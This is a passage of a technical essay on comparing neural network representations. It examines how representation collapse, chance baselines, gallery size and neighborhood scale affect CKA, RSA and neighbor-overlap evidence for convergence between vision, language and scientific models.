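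RSA has the same problem, although its re-pairing baseline is close to zero. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems can easily get high RSA scores while classifying objects in different ways. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note that RSA has produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of deep networks with the primate visual system.

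Suppose, for example, that every animal in a test set stands on grass and every tool lies on a white table. One system sorts the photographs by the shape of the object, and the other by the color of the background. Their tables of distances match closely, and shuffling the photographs destroys the match, so the result looks highly significant. Adding more photographs of the same kind would make it look even more significant. To tell the two systems apart, one would have to photograph some of the tools on grass.

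## How can collapsed representations agree?

Two models can also agree because training has removed the same distinctions from both. Correcting for chance does not reveal this, because agreement between collapsed models can be far above chance. In one common method of training image models, a completely collapsed model satisfies the training objective perfectly, so engineers have to take deliberate steps to prevent collapse.

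### Why training for agreement permits collapse

Many image models learn without labels, by comparing altered copies of the same photograph. The training program crops a photograph at random in two ways, distorts the colors, and passes both copies, called views, through an encoder, the network that turns inputs into representations. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the two outputs, $z_i$ and $z_i'$, closer together. For a batch of $n$ photographs, the quantity to minimize, or loss, is

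$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - z_i' \rVert^2$$

The encoder is meant to keep what the views have in common, such as the dog, and drop what differs, such as the tint. But an encoder that produces the same vector for every input also makes every distance zero, which gives the lowest possible loss.

Contrastive methods remove this solution by also comparing different photographs, called negatives. A common loss, InfoNCE, has the following form for one photograph, as Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, write it:

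$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i' \rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i' \rVert^2/2} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2/2}}$$

With a constant encoder, every distance is zero and every exponential is 1, so the loss is $\log n$, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. An encoder that keeps views of one photograph together and different photographs far apart brings the loss close to zero. The drawback is that these methods need many negatives to work well.

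Other methods use no negatives. In SimSiam, a small extra network called a predictor is trained to predict one view's output, the target, from the other's. A stop-gradient treats the target as fixed, so training adjusts only the prediction to make the two match. BYOL, a related method, computes the target with a second encoder whose parameters are a running average of the first one's. A constant encoder still achieves the lowest possible loss under both methods. The stop-gradient changes only the path training takes, but in practice training usually produces an encoder that isn't constant. Researchers only partly understand why.

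Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, penalize collapse directly. They compute two penalties for each batch of $d$-dimensional outputs $Z$, where $z^j$ is the list of values in dimension $j$ and $C$ is the covariance matrix:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The variance penalty $v$ is positive whenever a dimension's standard deviation falls below 1. The covariance penalty $c$ is positive whenever two dimensions vary together. The total loss is $25s$, plus $25v$ and $c$ for each of the two views. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a constant encoder has a variance penalty of 0.99 per view and a total loss of 49.5, so it is no longer a good solution. An encoder that copies one varying number into all $d$ dimensions would avoid the variance penalty, but its covariance penalty would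 be $d - 1$ per view.

Bardes and colleagues measured the effect of each part by training image models for 100 passes through ImageNet. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its representations. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Training setup | No penalty | Variance only | Variance and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient, predictor and batch normalization (SimSiam) | 67.9 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
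| Stop-gradient and predictor | 35.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Stop-gradient | collapse | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| Batch normalization | collapse | 57.5 | 68.6 |
| None of these | collapse | 56.5 | 67.4 |

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. Without the penalties, removing it from SimSiam lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both it and the predictor led to collapse. The variance penalty alone prevented complete collapse in every setup. But in the setups without a predictor, accuracy was about 10 points lower than with both penalties, because the dimensions could still repeat one another.

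Two dimensions can satisfy both penalties and still depend strongly on each other. Suppose one dimension follows a standard normal distribution and a second equals the first with its sign flipped at random. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so neither penalty applies. Yet the first value determines the second up to its sign, so all the points lie on two crossing lines. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) prove in *LeJEPA* that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and variance) cannot guarantee a match to the whole distribution. VICReg's penalties correspond to matching two moments.

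LeJEPA instead pushes the whole distribution of outputs toward a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions would take a lot of computation. But two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line are identical, so at each training step LeJEPA compares projections one line at a time.

1. Draw a set of random directions (Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024) and project the batch onto each.
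2. For each direction, compute the average of $e^{itz}$ over the projected values $z$, at several values of $t$.
3. Penalize the squared difference from $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is what a standard normal distribution would give.

The loss adds this penalty, with a weight of 0.05, to a term that draws each view toward the average of the photograph's main views. If the encoder is constant, the average in step 2 has magnitude 1 at every $t$, far from the target. In a simulation with 512 dimensions, Balestriero and LeCun placed the crossing lines in two of the dimensions, and 16 new directions per step were enough to find and unfold the lines. Their method needs no stop-gradient, predictor or second encoder, and a linear classifier on its largest ImageNet encoders reached 79 percent accuracy.

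Avoiding collapse raises the CKA score that unrelated models get by chance. Two unrelated encoders, each with 512 equally spread dimensions, have an effective dimension of about 341 on a sample of 1,024 inputs, so their expected CKA is about one third. A collapsed representation has a low effective dimension, so its chance baseline is near zero. Calibration therefore lowers the scores of well-spread models but barely changes those of collapsed ones.

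### Complete collapse

When a model gives every input the same vector, the cosine similarity is 1 both between two views of the same photograph and between photographs of a dog and a bridge. Someone who monitored only the similarity between views would conclude that training had succeeded.

CKA is undefined for completely collapsed representations. Centering subtracts the average vector from every representation, which leaves only zeros, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. RSA is also undefined, because it correlates distances and here all distances are equal. The Procrustes distance between two completely collapsed models, however, is zero after centering, which is formally a perfect fit.

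In a collapsed representation, all other inputs are equally near, so neighbor overlap depends on how the software breaks ties. Random tie-breaking gives the chance level $k/(n-1)$ on average. A program that always picks the inputs with the lowest indices will pick the same ones in both models and report perfect overlap.

Exactly constant outputs are rare, and a nearly collapsed model still produces tiny variations. CKA ignores overall scale, so its score is the same whether these variations are one part in a million or much larger. If the variations in both models followed the average brightness of each photograph, CKA would be near 1.

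### Dimensional collapse

Negatives do not prevent milder forms of collapse. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a contrastive method, on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional outputs on photographs it had not seen in training. Several of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along their main directions, were practically zero.

They trace the loss to two causes. One is strong distortion of the views. In a simplified encoder with a single weight matrix, $z = Wx$, and noise as the distortion, the weights change during training according to

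$$\dot{W} = W(\hat{\Sigma}_0 - \hat{\Sigma}_1)$$

Here $\hat{\Sigma}_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between inputs, and $\hat{\Sigma}_1$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of the same input. In a direction where the distortion is larger than the variation among inputs, $\hat{\Sigma}_0 - \hat{\Sigma}_1$ is negative and the weights shrink toward zero. Strong random recoloring of photographs, for example, could remove color from the representation this way. Two encoders trained with the same distortions would then lose the same directions, and their representations would appear to confirm each other.

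The other cause arises when distortion is mild and the network has more than one layer. In a network with two weight matrices, the directions of the matrices align during training. The strength of a direction in one matrix then grows at a rate proportional to its current value times the square of its strength in the other. Directions that start out weak therefore grow much more slowly. In a two-layer simulation with 16 dimensions, the weakest directions remained much smaller than the rest.

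Whether collapse appears also depends on which layer is examined. Methods such as SimCLR usually place a small network, the projector, between the representation and the loss, and discard it after training. Jing and colleagues found that the representation collapsed along some directions when they trained without a projector, but that only the projector's outputs did when they trained with one.

If both models kept one direction, and it was the same one, every score would be perfect. A less extreme case is more instructive. Suppose each model has 100 uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1. The models share the large direction, while the other 99 are unrelated between them. With many inputs, the CKA formula in terms of directions gives

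$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100 \times 100}{100^2 + 99 \times 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}099} = 0.99$$

But a linear map from one model to the other can predict only the shared direction, which carries 100 of the 199 units of variance. The explained share is therefore 0.50. CKA squares the variance along each direction, so the unrelated half of the variance contributes less than 1 percent of the denominator.

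Calibrating against chance barely changes the CKA of 0.99, because the effective dimension is $199^2/10{,}099$, or 3.9, which gives a chance baseline of only 0.004 with 1,000 inputs. Rescaling every direction to variance 1 first would lower CKA to 0.01. Neighbor overlap would be only a few percent even without rescaling, with ten neighbors and 1,000 inputs, because inputs that are close along the shared direction still differ along the other 99, which are unrelated between the models.

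### Neural collapse

Networks trained with labels can collapse in a more orderly way. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers across three types of network, seven datasets and a range of learning rates. They kept training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, and studied the last layer before the output. In that layer, the representations of images with the same label moved toward their average. The averages for different labels moved toward equal distances from the overall center and equal angles from one another, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ labels, or about −0.11 for ten labels. The networks came to pick the label with the nearest average.

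Representation collapse is unrelated to model collapse, the deterioration of generative models trained on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.

When every label has the same number of images, the centered Gram matrix in the collapsed state depends only on the labels. For ten labels, *Structure Before Collapse* gives a matrix whose entries, up to scale, are 0.9 for two images with the same label and −0.1 for two with different labels. Cars are then as far from trucks as from dogs, even if images were arranged by shared attributes earlier in training. Any two classifiers that reach this state on the same labels have the same matrix, so CKA, RSA and the fitted linear map all give 1.

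In a sample of 1,000 training images, 100 for each label, each image has 99 others at exactly the same point, so its ten nearest neighbors are an arbitrary choice among those 99. If each model breaks ties at random, the expected overlap is 10/99, or about 0.10. This is ten times the chance level because the neighbors always come from the correct label.

The agreement is real, and no correction for chance should remove it. It shows that the networks learned the same ten labels, but not that they recognize them in the same way. A network that uses shape and one that uses background can both reach this state, with a CKA of 1, when trained on the earlier photographs of animals on grass and tools on white tables. If one network instead learned ten object labels and the other learned ten background labels from the same photographs, with every combination equally common, their CKA would be 0.

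The table compares the worked cases, assuming 1,000 inputs, ten neighbors and random tie-breaking.

| Case | Linear CKA | Linear map, $R^2$ | Neighbor overlap | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | undefined | undefined | 0.01 | undefined |
| One shared direction, 99 unrelated | 0.99 | 0.50 | a few percent | 3.9 |
| Neural collapse, ten labels | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9 |

Real networks come close to neural collapse mainly on the images they were trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a standard ResNet-18 classifier does not reach it on new images from the same collection. Two classifiers could therefore score almost 1 on training images and lower on new ones, where differences within each label remain. Researchers also disagree about whether collapse is desirable. Papyan and colleagues found that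 accuracy on new images and resistance to deliberate perturbations improved as collapse developed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training images accompanied worse performance, including on other tasks.

### Scientific models on unfamiliar molecules

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* that collapse explains some of the agreement between trained models in use today. They compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, many of them variants of a few designs. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, some take molecules written as strings of characters, and some are general language models. They passed 50,000 structures from each of five datasets through the models and compared the last hidden layers.

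Most of the models that take atomic positions were trained on OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials. On these materials, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more like those of the best model, while weak models differed from one another. On OMol25, a collection of mostly organic molecules unlike the data most of the models were trained on, nearly all of them predicted energies poorly. Yet scores that compare whole arrangements showed more agreement than on the inorganic materials, while scores based on near neighbors showed less. The models also grouped by architecture, whereas on the inorganic materials they had grouped by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto a shared representation that contained little information.

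Their evidence for collapse is indirect and rests mainly on a measure called information imbalance. For each structure, one finds its nearest neighbor in the first model and looks up that neighbor's rank in the second. The measure is the average rank, doubled and divided by the number of structures, so 0 means identical nearest neighbors and 1 means no relation. Values near 0 in both directions show that two models contain much the same information, but not that they contain little. The measure is also coarse. With 50,000 structures, an average rank of 500 gives 0.02, which looks nearly identical, although the two models might share none of their 25 nearest neighbors. This would explain how agreement could be higher by this measure but lower by the neighbor-based score.

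The poor energy predictions are the best evidence that information was missing from the representations, but they could have another cause. The final step from representation to energy was trained on other structures, and OMol25's energies come from a different quantum-mechanical approximation than OMat24's. Retraining only that final step on molecules would show whether the representations still contained the information needed to predict energy.

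Edamadaka and colleagues estimated that about 10 variables are needed to describe the representations of both the familiar materials and the unfamiliar molecules, so a direct count of dimensions does not show a collapse. Because this estimate uses distances between close neighbors, it can remain high even when a few directions carry most of the variance. The models may therefore have kept many small distinctions while sharing only a few large ones, as in the example with 99 unrelated directions. The covariance spectra of the representations on the two datasets would show whether a few directions carry most of the variance.

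The grouping by architecture has another possible explanation. Two networks can agree simply because both preserve similarities present in the inputs, as the comparison of random networks showed. On molecules very different from those in training, a network's architecture may determine which of those similarities it preserves.

### Social-JEPA

*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that models trained on different views of the same scenes learn the same geometry, up to a linear map. Each model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which hides parts of an image and predicts their representation from the visible parts. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, with a stop-gradient on the target. As in BYOL, the targets come from an encoder whose weights are a running average of the trained encoder's weights.

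Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each viewpoint, with no shared parameters or data. One dataset, smallNORB, contains photographs of toys from many angles, and another, nuScenes, comes from cameras mounted around a car. After training, they paired the models' representations of the same toy or moment, fitted a linear map $W$ on some of the pairs, and tested it on the others.

| Views | Variance explained, $R^2$ | Neighbor overlap, $k=10$ |
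|---|---|---|
| Toys, 0° and 160° | 0.891 | 0.73 |
| Car, front and rear cameras | 0.852 | 0.66 |
| Car, front and side cameras | 0.838 | 0.64 |

These are high values for held-out pairs, and they hardly varied across repeated training runs. But a control weakens the claim that they come from shared structure in the world. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the toy photographs, destroying every shape, $R^2$ was still 0.616. Shuffling preserves overall brightness and contrast, and the paired photographs had the same lighting. Neighbor overlap fell much further, from 0.73 to 0.14, so it is better evidence that the models share more than crude properties like these.

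Some other results are hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, where the two models differed only in how training distorted the images, one table gives an $R^2$ of 0.873 and another 0.489. The paper presents JEPA as the easiest kind of model to align, yet MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 0.987 on the toys.

The theoretical argument does not exclude collapse. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an encoder $f$ and a predictor $p$ have zero loss, so do

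$$f_A(x) = A f(x), \qquad p_A(z) = A\,p(A^{-1}z)$$

for any invertible matrix $A$. Solutions therefore come in families whose members differ by a linear map. The proof does not show that all solutions belong to one family. A constant encoder, with a predictor that returns the same constant, also has zero loss and satisfies the theorem. No invertible map connects it to an encoder that distinguishes its inputs.

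A companion result bounds how much a change of coordinates $A$ can alter a loss above zero. If $A$ shrinks every representation to a tenth of its size, the loss falls to a hundredth of its value. Smaller representations therefore score better on this measure, and the limit is complete collapse. Zhang and colleagues assume that the representations are not degenerate. In practice, the stop-gradient and the running-average encoder have to prevent collapse, and the theory does not model how they do so.

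The measurements rule out more than the theory does. Completely collapsed models could not have produced an overlap of 0.73 on held-out pairs, except through an artifact such as fixed tie-breaking. It is harder to tell whether the representations had lost most of their dimensions, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled each of the 384 dimensions to variance 1 before fitting the map. This hides differences in scale, and they report neither the original variances nor the spectrum.

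The only published figure relevant to lost dimensions is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $W$, which was 1.68 for the toys. If the first model had no variation in some direction, the fitted map would normally give that direction almost no weight, and the ratio would be huge. A ratio of 1.68 is therefore evidence against a complete loss of directions, but it does not measure how unevenly the variance is spread. For example, if both models had variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 along matching directions, the best map would be a rotation with a ratio of exactly 1.

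A practical test adds little evidence that $W$ translates usefully between the models. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one model's representations and applied it to the other's. It reached 51.7 percent accuracy after translation through $W$ and 49.6 percent with no translation. If the two models used unrelated coordinates, the untranslated classifier should have performed at chance. So either chance on this task is close to 50 percent, or the models already shared much of their coordinate system.

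### Measurements to report with a score

Four measurements would show whether a high agreement score could come from collapse. The first three need only the representations used to compute the score, and the fourth also needs labels.

| Measurement | How to compute it | Sign of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | $1 - \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2 / \mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x_i \rVert^2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average representation | Near 0 in complete collapse |
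| Spectrum | Variances along the principal directions, in order, on a logarithmic scale | A sharp drop in dimensional collapse |
| Effective dimension | The participation ratio of those variances | Far below the layer's width in dimensional collapse |
| Within-class spread | $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W / \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_T$, the share of the variance that lies within labels | Near 0 in neural collapse |

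The first measurement can also be close to 0 in a healthy network, if the network adds a large constant to every representation. Comparing the remaining variation with the rounding error of the computation helps distinguish this case from collapse. The spectrum is worth plotting even when the effective dimension is available, because an effective dimension of 3.9 could come from four nearly equal directions or, as in the worked example, from one large direction and 99 small ones.

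Researchers should take these measurements for both models before any rescaling, using the same inputs and layer as the score. The values can differ between training images and new ones, and between a projector's output and the representation before it. A low value is not always a fault. Edamadaka and colleagues found that about five variables were enough for a collection of very small molecules, probably because such molecules differ in few ways.

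When the inputs are labeled, one can also subtract each label's average representation from the representations of its members and recompute the score. This would leave nothing to compare between two fully collapsed classifiers, but if the networks keep some spread within each label, the new score measures how closely they agree on differences within a label, such as those between one dog and another.

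## How fine is the structure that models share?

Two models can both separate dogs from bridges but differ in which dogs they represent as similar. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from measuring how many of an input's ten nearest neighbors two models share, in a set of 1,024 inputs. With so few inputs, this measure tests little more than whether the models share broad categories.

### Ten neighbors among a thousand inputs

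Suppose two models sort photographs into the same 100 equally common categories and keep the categories far apart, but arrange the photographs inside each category in unrelated ways. With 1,000 photographs, each category has ten members. A photograph's nine nearest neighbors are then the other nine members of its category in both models, so the overlap at $k=9$ is 1. With 100,000 photographs, each category has 1,000 members, and a photograph's nine nearest neighbors in one model are unrelated to its nine nearest in the other. The overlap falls to 9/999 on average, or about 0.009, although neither model has changed. Raising $k$ to 999 brings it back to 1.

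Shared categories alone would therefore produce an overlap that holds steady only when $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Testing for finer agreement requires keeping $k$ small while adding inputs.

Koepke and colleagues measured how close nearest neighbors are in the original test set. In the language model OpenLLaMA, the cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbor averaged 0.50 among the set's 1,024 Wikipedia captions and 0.76 among a million captions. For images in the vision model DINOv2, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.91. In the small set, an input's nearest neighbor often has an unrelated subject, and two models may share that neighbor because the set contains no better match.

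### Galleries of up to 15 million pairs

Koepke and colleagues then kept the 1,024 images and captions as queries and enlarged the gallery, the set from which each query's neighbors come. They used a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from the web, after filtering out near-duplicates. As the gallery grew from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. When they set $k$ to 1 percent of the gallery, the overlap stayed about the same.

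Matching ten neighbors might be harder in a larger gallery, even for similar models. As a control, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 at $k=1$, and two sizes of DINOv2 kept 0.35 to 0.45. The models in each pair come from the same family, which makes the control easy to pass. But DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which were trained differently, also kept far more of their overlap than the image-text pair did. No same-modality pair lost more than about half of its overlap, while the image-text pair lost about 98 percent at $k=1$.

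The overlap also fell with other vision and language models, and when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers at each gallery size. New captions of about 500 words raised the overlap, but it still fell as the gallery grew. Pairings of text with video and with audio showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million inputs. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a large multiple of chance is not evidence of convergence. The overlap is some evidence of agreement finer than broad categories, since two models that shared only 100 categories would have an overlap of about 0.00007. However, most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues show are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly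 differently. It is unclear how much of the finer agreement would remain without them.

### Many captions for one image

The original test also pairs each image with exactly one caption, although many captions can fit an image and many images can fit a caption. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this one-to-one pairing with a dataset that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each photograph. The overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

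This drop is weak evidence against convergence. With 12 images per prompt, an image's nearest neighbors are mostly other images made from the same prompt. The language model has only one copy of each prompt, so a prompt's nearest neighbors must be other prompts. The two neighbor lists therefore differ even if both models arrange the subjects in the same way. CKA and RSA barely changed on the same data (CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added), so Koepke and colleagues treat the drop as a limitation of neighbor overlap.

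### Where image and text models differ

To locate the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 500-word captions and kept only the main directions of each representation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was highest, at 0.75, when they kept three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. The same truncation changed CKA by 0.01, because the three directions account for 80 percent of its weight. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models lost at most 0.02 on either score.

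In each model, the distances computed from three directions had a rank correlation of only about 0.7 with the model's full set of distances. The remaining directions therefore also contain structure, which the other model does not match.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports this picture with a different method. It groups the inputs into clusters and finds that image and text models agree much more on how the cluster centers are arranged than on how the members within a cluster are arranged. The first ten principal directions account for most of the agreement.

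One of Koepke and colleagues' own results fits less well with the idea that the disagreement lies mainly within classes. Inside single ImageNet classes, RSA between image and text models reached 77 to 85 percent of the level that vision models reach with one another, compared with only 51 to 58 percent over all photographs. The within-class figure may be high partly because vision models also agree less with one another there, which lowers the baseline.

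Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Agreement rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then leveled off below the agreement within one modality. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that shorter captions lower neighbor overlap but leave the ranking of model pairs largely unchanged.

### From neighbor sets to full distances

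Shi and colleagues argue that studies of the same models reach conflicting conclusions because they test relations of different strength. They call one relation stronger than another if the first determines the second. For example, distances are stronger than neighbors, because every input's neighbors can be worked out from all the distances, but not the reverse. The table lists the relations from weakest to strongest.

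| Relation that the models share | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Which $k$ inputs are nearest to each input | Neighbor overlap |
| How all other inputs rank by distance from each input | Neighbor overlap at every $k$ |
| The order of all distances | RSA with a rank correlation |
| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA |
| All distances exactly | The Platonic hypothesis, for its idealized learners |

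Perfect agreement in one row implies perfect agreement in every row above it. A high score in one row doesn't imply high scores in the rows above, as the earlier example of six inputs in two groups showed. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from the first row, although the hypothesis makes a claim about the last.

For neighbor overlap, the outcome also depends on scale, meaning how far an input's $k$-th neighbor is. Shi and colleagues describe this distance as a boundary around the input. The second model replaces a neighbor when it moves one input out across the boundary and another in. Let $\kappa$ be the expected number that move out, measured at the boundary where equally many are expected to move in. If the inputs are independent draws, then under mild conditions

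$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{neighbors replaced}] - \kappa\,\big| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

The expected overlap is therefore roughly $1 - \kappa/k$. Adding inputs while keeping $k$ fixed moves the boundary closer. A disagreement about distances that was too small to matter before can then move inputs across the boundary.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect using 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from the COCO collection. At $k=10$, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of photographs increased. Overlap fell much less for other kinds of pairs. The table shows the change for each doubling of the number of inputs, calculated from their fitted slopes.

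| Pair | Median change in overlap per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two training runs of the language model Pythia-410M | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Chance | −50% |

At the same ratio of neighbors to inputs, the medians for $k=100$ were within 4 percent of those for $k=10$. Scores from test sets of different sizes are therefore comparable if this ratio is the same. The theorem has less direct support. Shi and colleagues planned to test its predictions on new data, but none of their methods for estimating $\kappa$ passed a preliminary check, so they did not run the test.

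They conclude that the drop found by Koepke and colleagues comes at least partly from the change to a finer scale. This explains the drop but doesn't support the claim that the models agree at a fine scale. The two Pythia runs kept nearly all of their overlap as the scale became finer, so a finer scale lowers the score only when models disagree at that scale, as vision and language models evidently do.

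### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on it, so comparing the two scores changes two things at once. The paper therefore uses minimum spanning trees to build a global score that ignores the size of distances.

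To build such a tree, one links the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest pair that no chain of links already connects, and continues until every input is connected. For $n$ inputs, this takes $n-1$ links. The score is the share of links that two models have in common.

On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, all 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model scored above chance after calibration, and larger models generally scored higher. You et al. conclude that relations among inputs converge globally as well as locally. But the new score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbor overlap, so it may add little to that measure.

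Shi and colleagues prove that it adds less than it seems to. Each tree links every input to its nearest neighbor, because no shorter link can connect that input to another. The following trees for the six inputs show the consequence.

| Model | Links in the tree |
|---|---|
| A | a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e, e–f |
| B | a–c, b–c, b–d, d–f, e–f |

The models share the links b–c and e–f, so the score is 2/5. Each shared link connects an input to its nearest neighbor. The one global fact on which the models agree is that a, b and c are far from d, e and f. The score does not reflect this agreement because each tree joins the two groups by a single link, and that link differs between the models. It is c–d in model A and b–d in model B.

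Shi et al. found much the same in 136 pairs of vision and language models, tested on 2,047 inputs. Links to nearest neighbors made up a median of 87.5 percent of the shared links at the middle layers and 88.9 percent at the last layers. Such links also made up about 85 percent of each tree, so they were almost bound to make up most of the shared links. The number of other shared links exceeded chance in at least 93 percent of pairs, which is some evidence of agreement beyond nearest neighbors. But Shi et al. could not establish that this agreement grows with model size, as the claim of global convergence requires. You et al. themselves note that individual links in a tree need not be long.

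Their other finding concerns distances. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as the models disagree about its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_X(i,j) - \log \tilde{D}_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is a distance divided by the model's 90th-percentile distance, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the comparison stricter. A link that is 10 percent longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost 0 at $\tau = 0.01$. Neighbor overlap kept 39 percent of its unweighted value at $\tau = 0.1$ and 6 percent at $\tau = 0.01$, while tree overlap kept 35 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

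A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, so it is more informative to look at how the trend with model size changes. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and weighted neighbor overlap fell from 0.74 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.29 at $\tau = 0.0001$. For trees, it fell from 0.65 to 0.13. You et al. infer that models converge on relations but much less on distances. However, noise may account for part of the decline. At the strictest setting, a 0.1 percent difference in length removes nearly all of a link's weight, so the score depends on a few lengths that happen to be nearly equal.

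A test by Shi and colleagues suggests that vision and language models disagree about which distances are larger, as well as about the spacing between them, even though the models share some neighbors. If two models ranked all distances in the same order and differed only in spacing, a rising curve could convert one model's distances into the other's. On the 136 pairs tested, the best rising curve explained only about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

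### Near and distant sentences in 16 language models

Image and text models might differ on details because photographs and captions contain different information. This explanation does not apply to language models given the same sentences. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, from BERT to models with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections.

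They used a version of RSA that can concentrate on close pairs. It ranks all pairs of sentences by distance in each model, once, and then computes a weighted correlation of the ranks:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\, \tilde{u}_{ij}\, \tilde{v}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\, \tilde{u}_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\, \tilde{v}_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $\tilde{u}_{ij}$ and $\tilde{v}_{ij}$ are the ranks of a pair in the two models, minus their weighted averages. In the main version, $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbors in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ is at its maximum, every pair has weight 1 and the score equals ordinary RSA.

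The score was about 0.53 over all pairs, about 0.31 with neighborhoods of 20 percent of the sentences, and near 0.10 with the smallest neighborhoods, of 50 sentences. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models agree on the broad layout but much less on local detail.

The way pairs are selected probably exaggerates the contrast. A pair counts if it is close in either model, so the selection includes many pairs that are close in one model and farther apart in the other. This lowers the correlation even if the models disagree equally at every distance. The local score can still be high. Wu and Khosla constructed an artificial case with identical arrangements inside groups but rearranged group centers, and the local score was 1.00 while the global one was 0.14. But interpreting 0.10 requires knowing what value equal disagreement at all distances would give.

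Another of their experiments avoids this selection. They generated groups of 50 sentences that share one property, such as meaning, and computed ordinary RSA within each group. The average was 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning and 0.52 for versions of the same task, compared with 0.48 across unrelated sentences. Only groups with the same grammatical form but different content were clearly lower, at 0.33. These results show that language models can agree on differences much finer than topic, although some of the differences between paraphrases are only in wording. They do not contradict the low local score, because paraphrases need not be close together in a model.

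### Rising agreement and weak agreement

Gröger and colleagues found that local agreement survives calibration, whereas Koepke and colleagues and Wu and Khosla found that it is weak. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Gröger and colleagues tested whether neighbor overlap rises from weaker models to stronger ones, while the others measured how high agreement is at a given grain for a given pair of models. For example, if overlap rises from 0.01 to 0.02 across a model family, it has doubled, but 98 percent of the neighbors still differ. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction and add that even when global agreement is stronger than local agreement, it does not necessarily grow faster with ability.

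"Local" also refers to different scales in different studies. Gröger and colleagues counted ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, or about 1 percent. When Koepke and colleagues counted ten among a million, agreement no longer rose with language-model ability. The rise returned when they counted 10,000 neighbors, again 1 percent. The established trend is thus that fairly coarse agreement grows with language-model ability.

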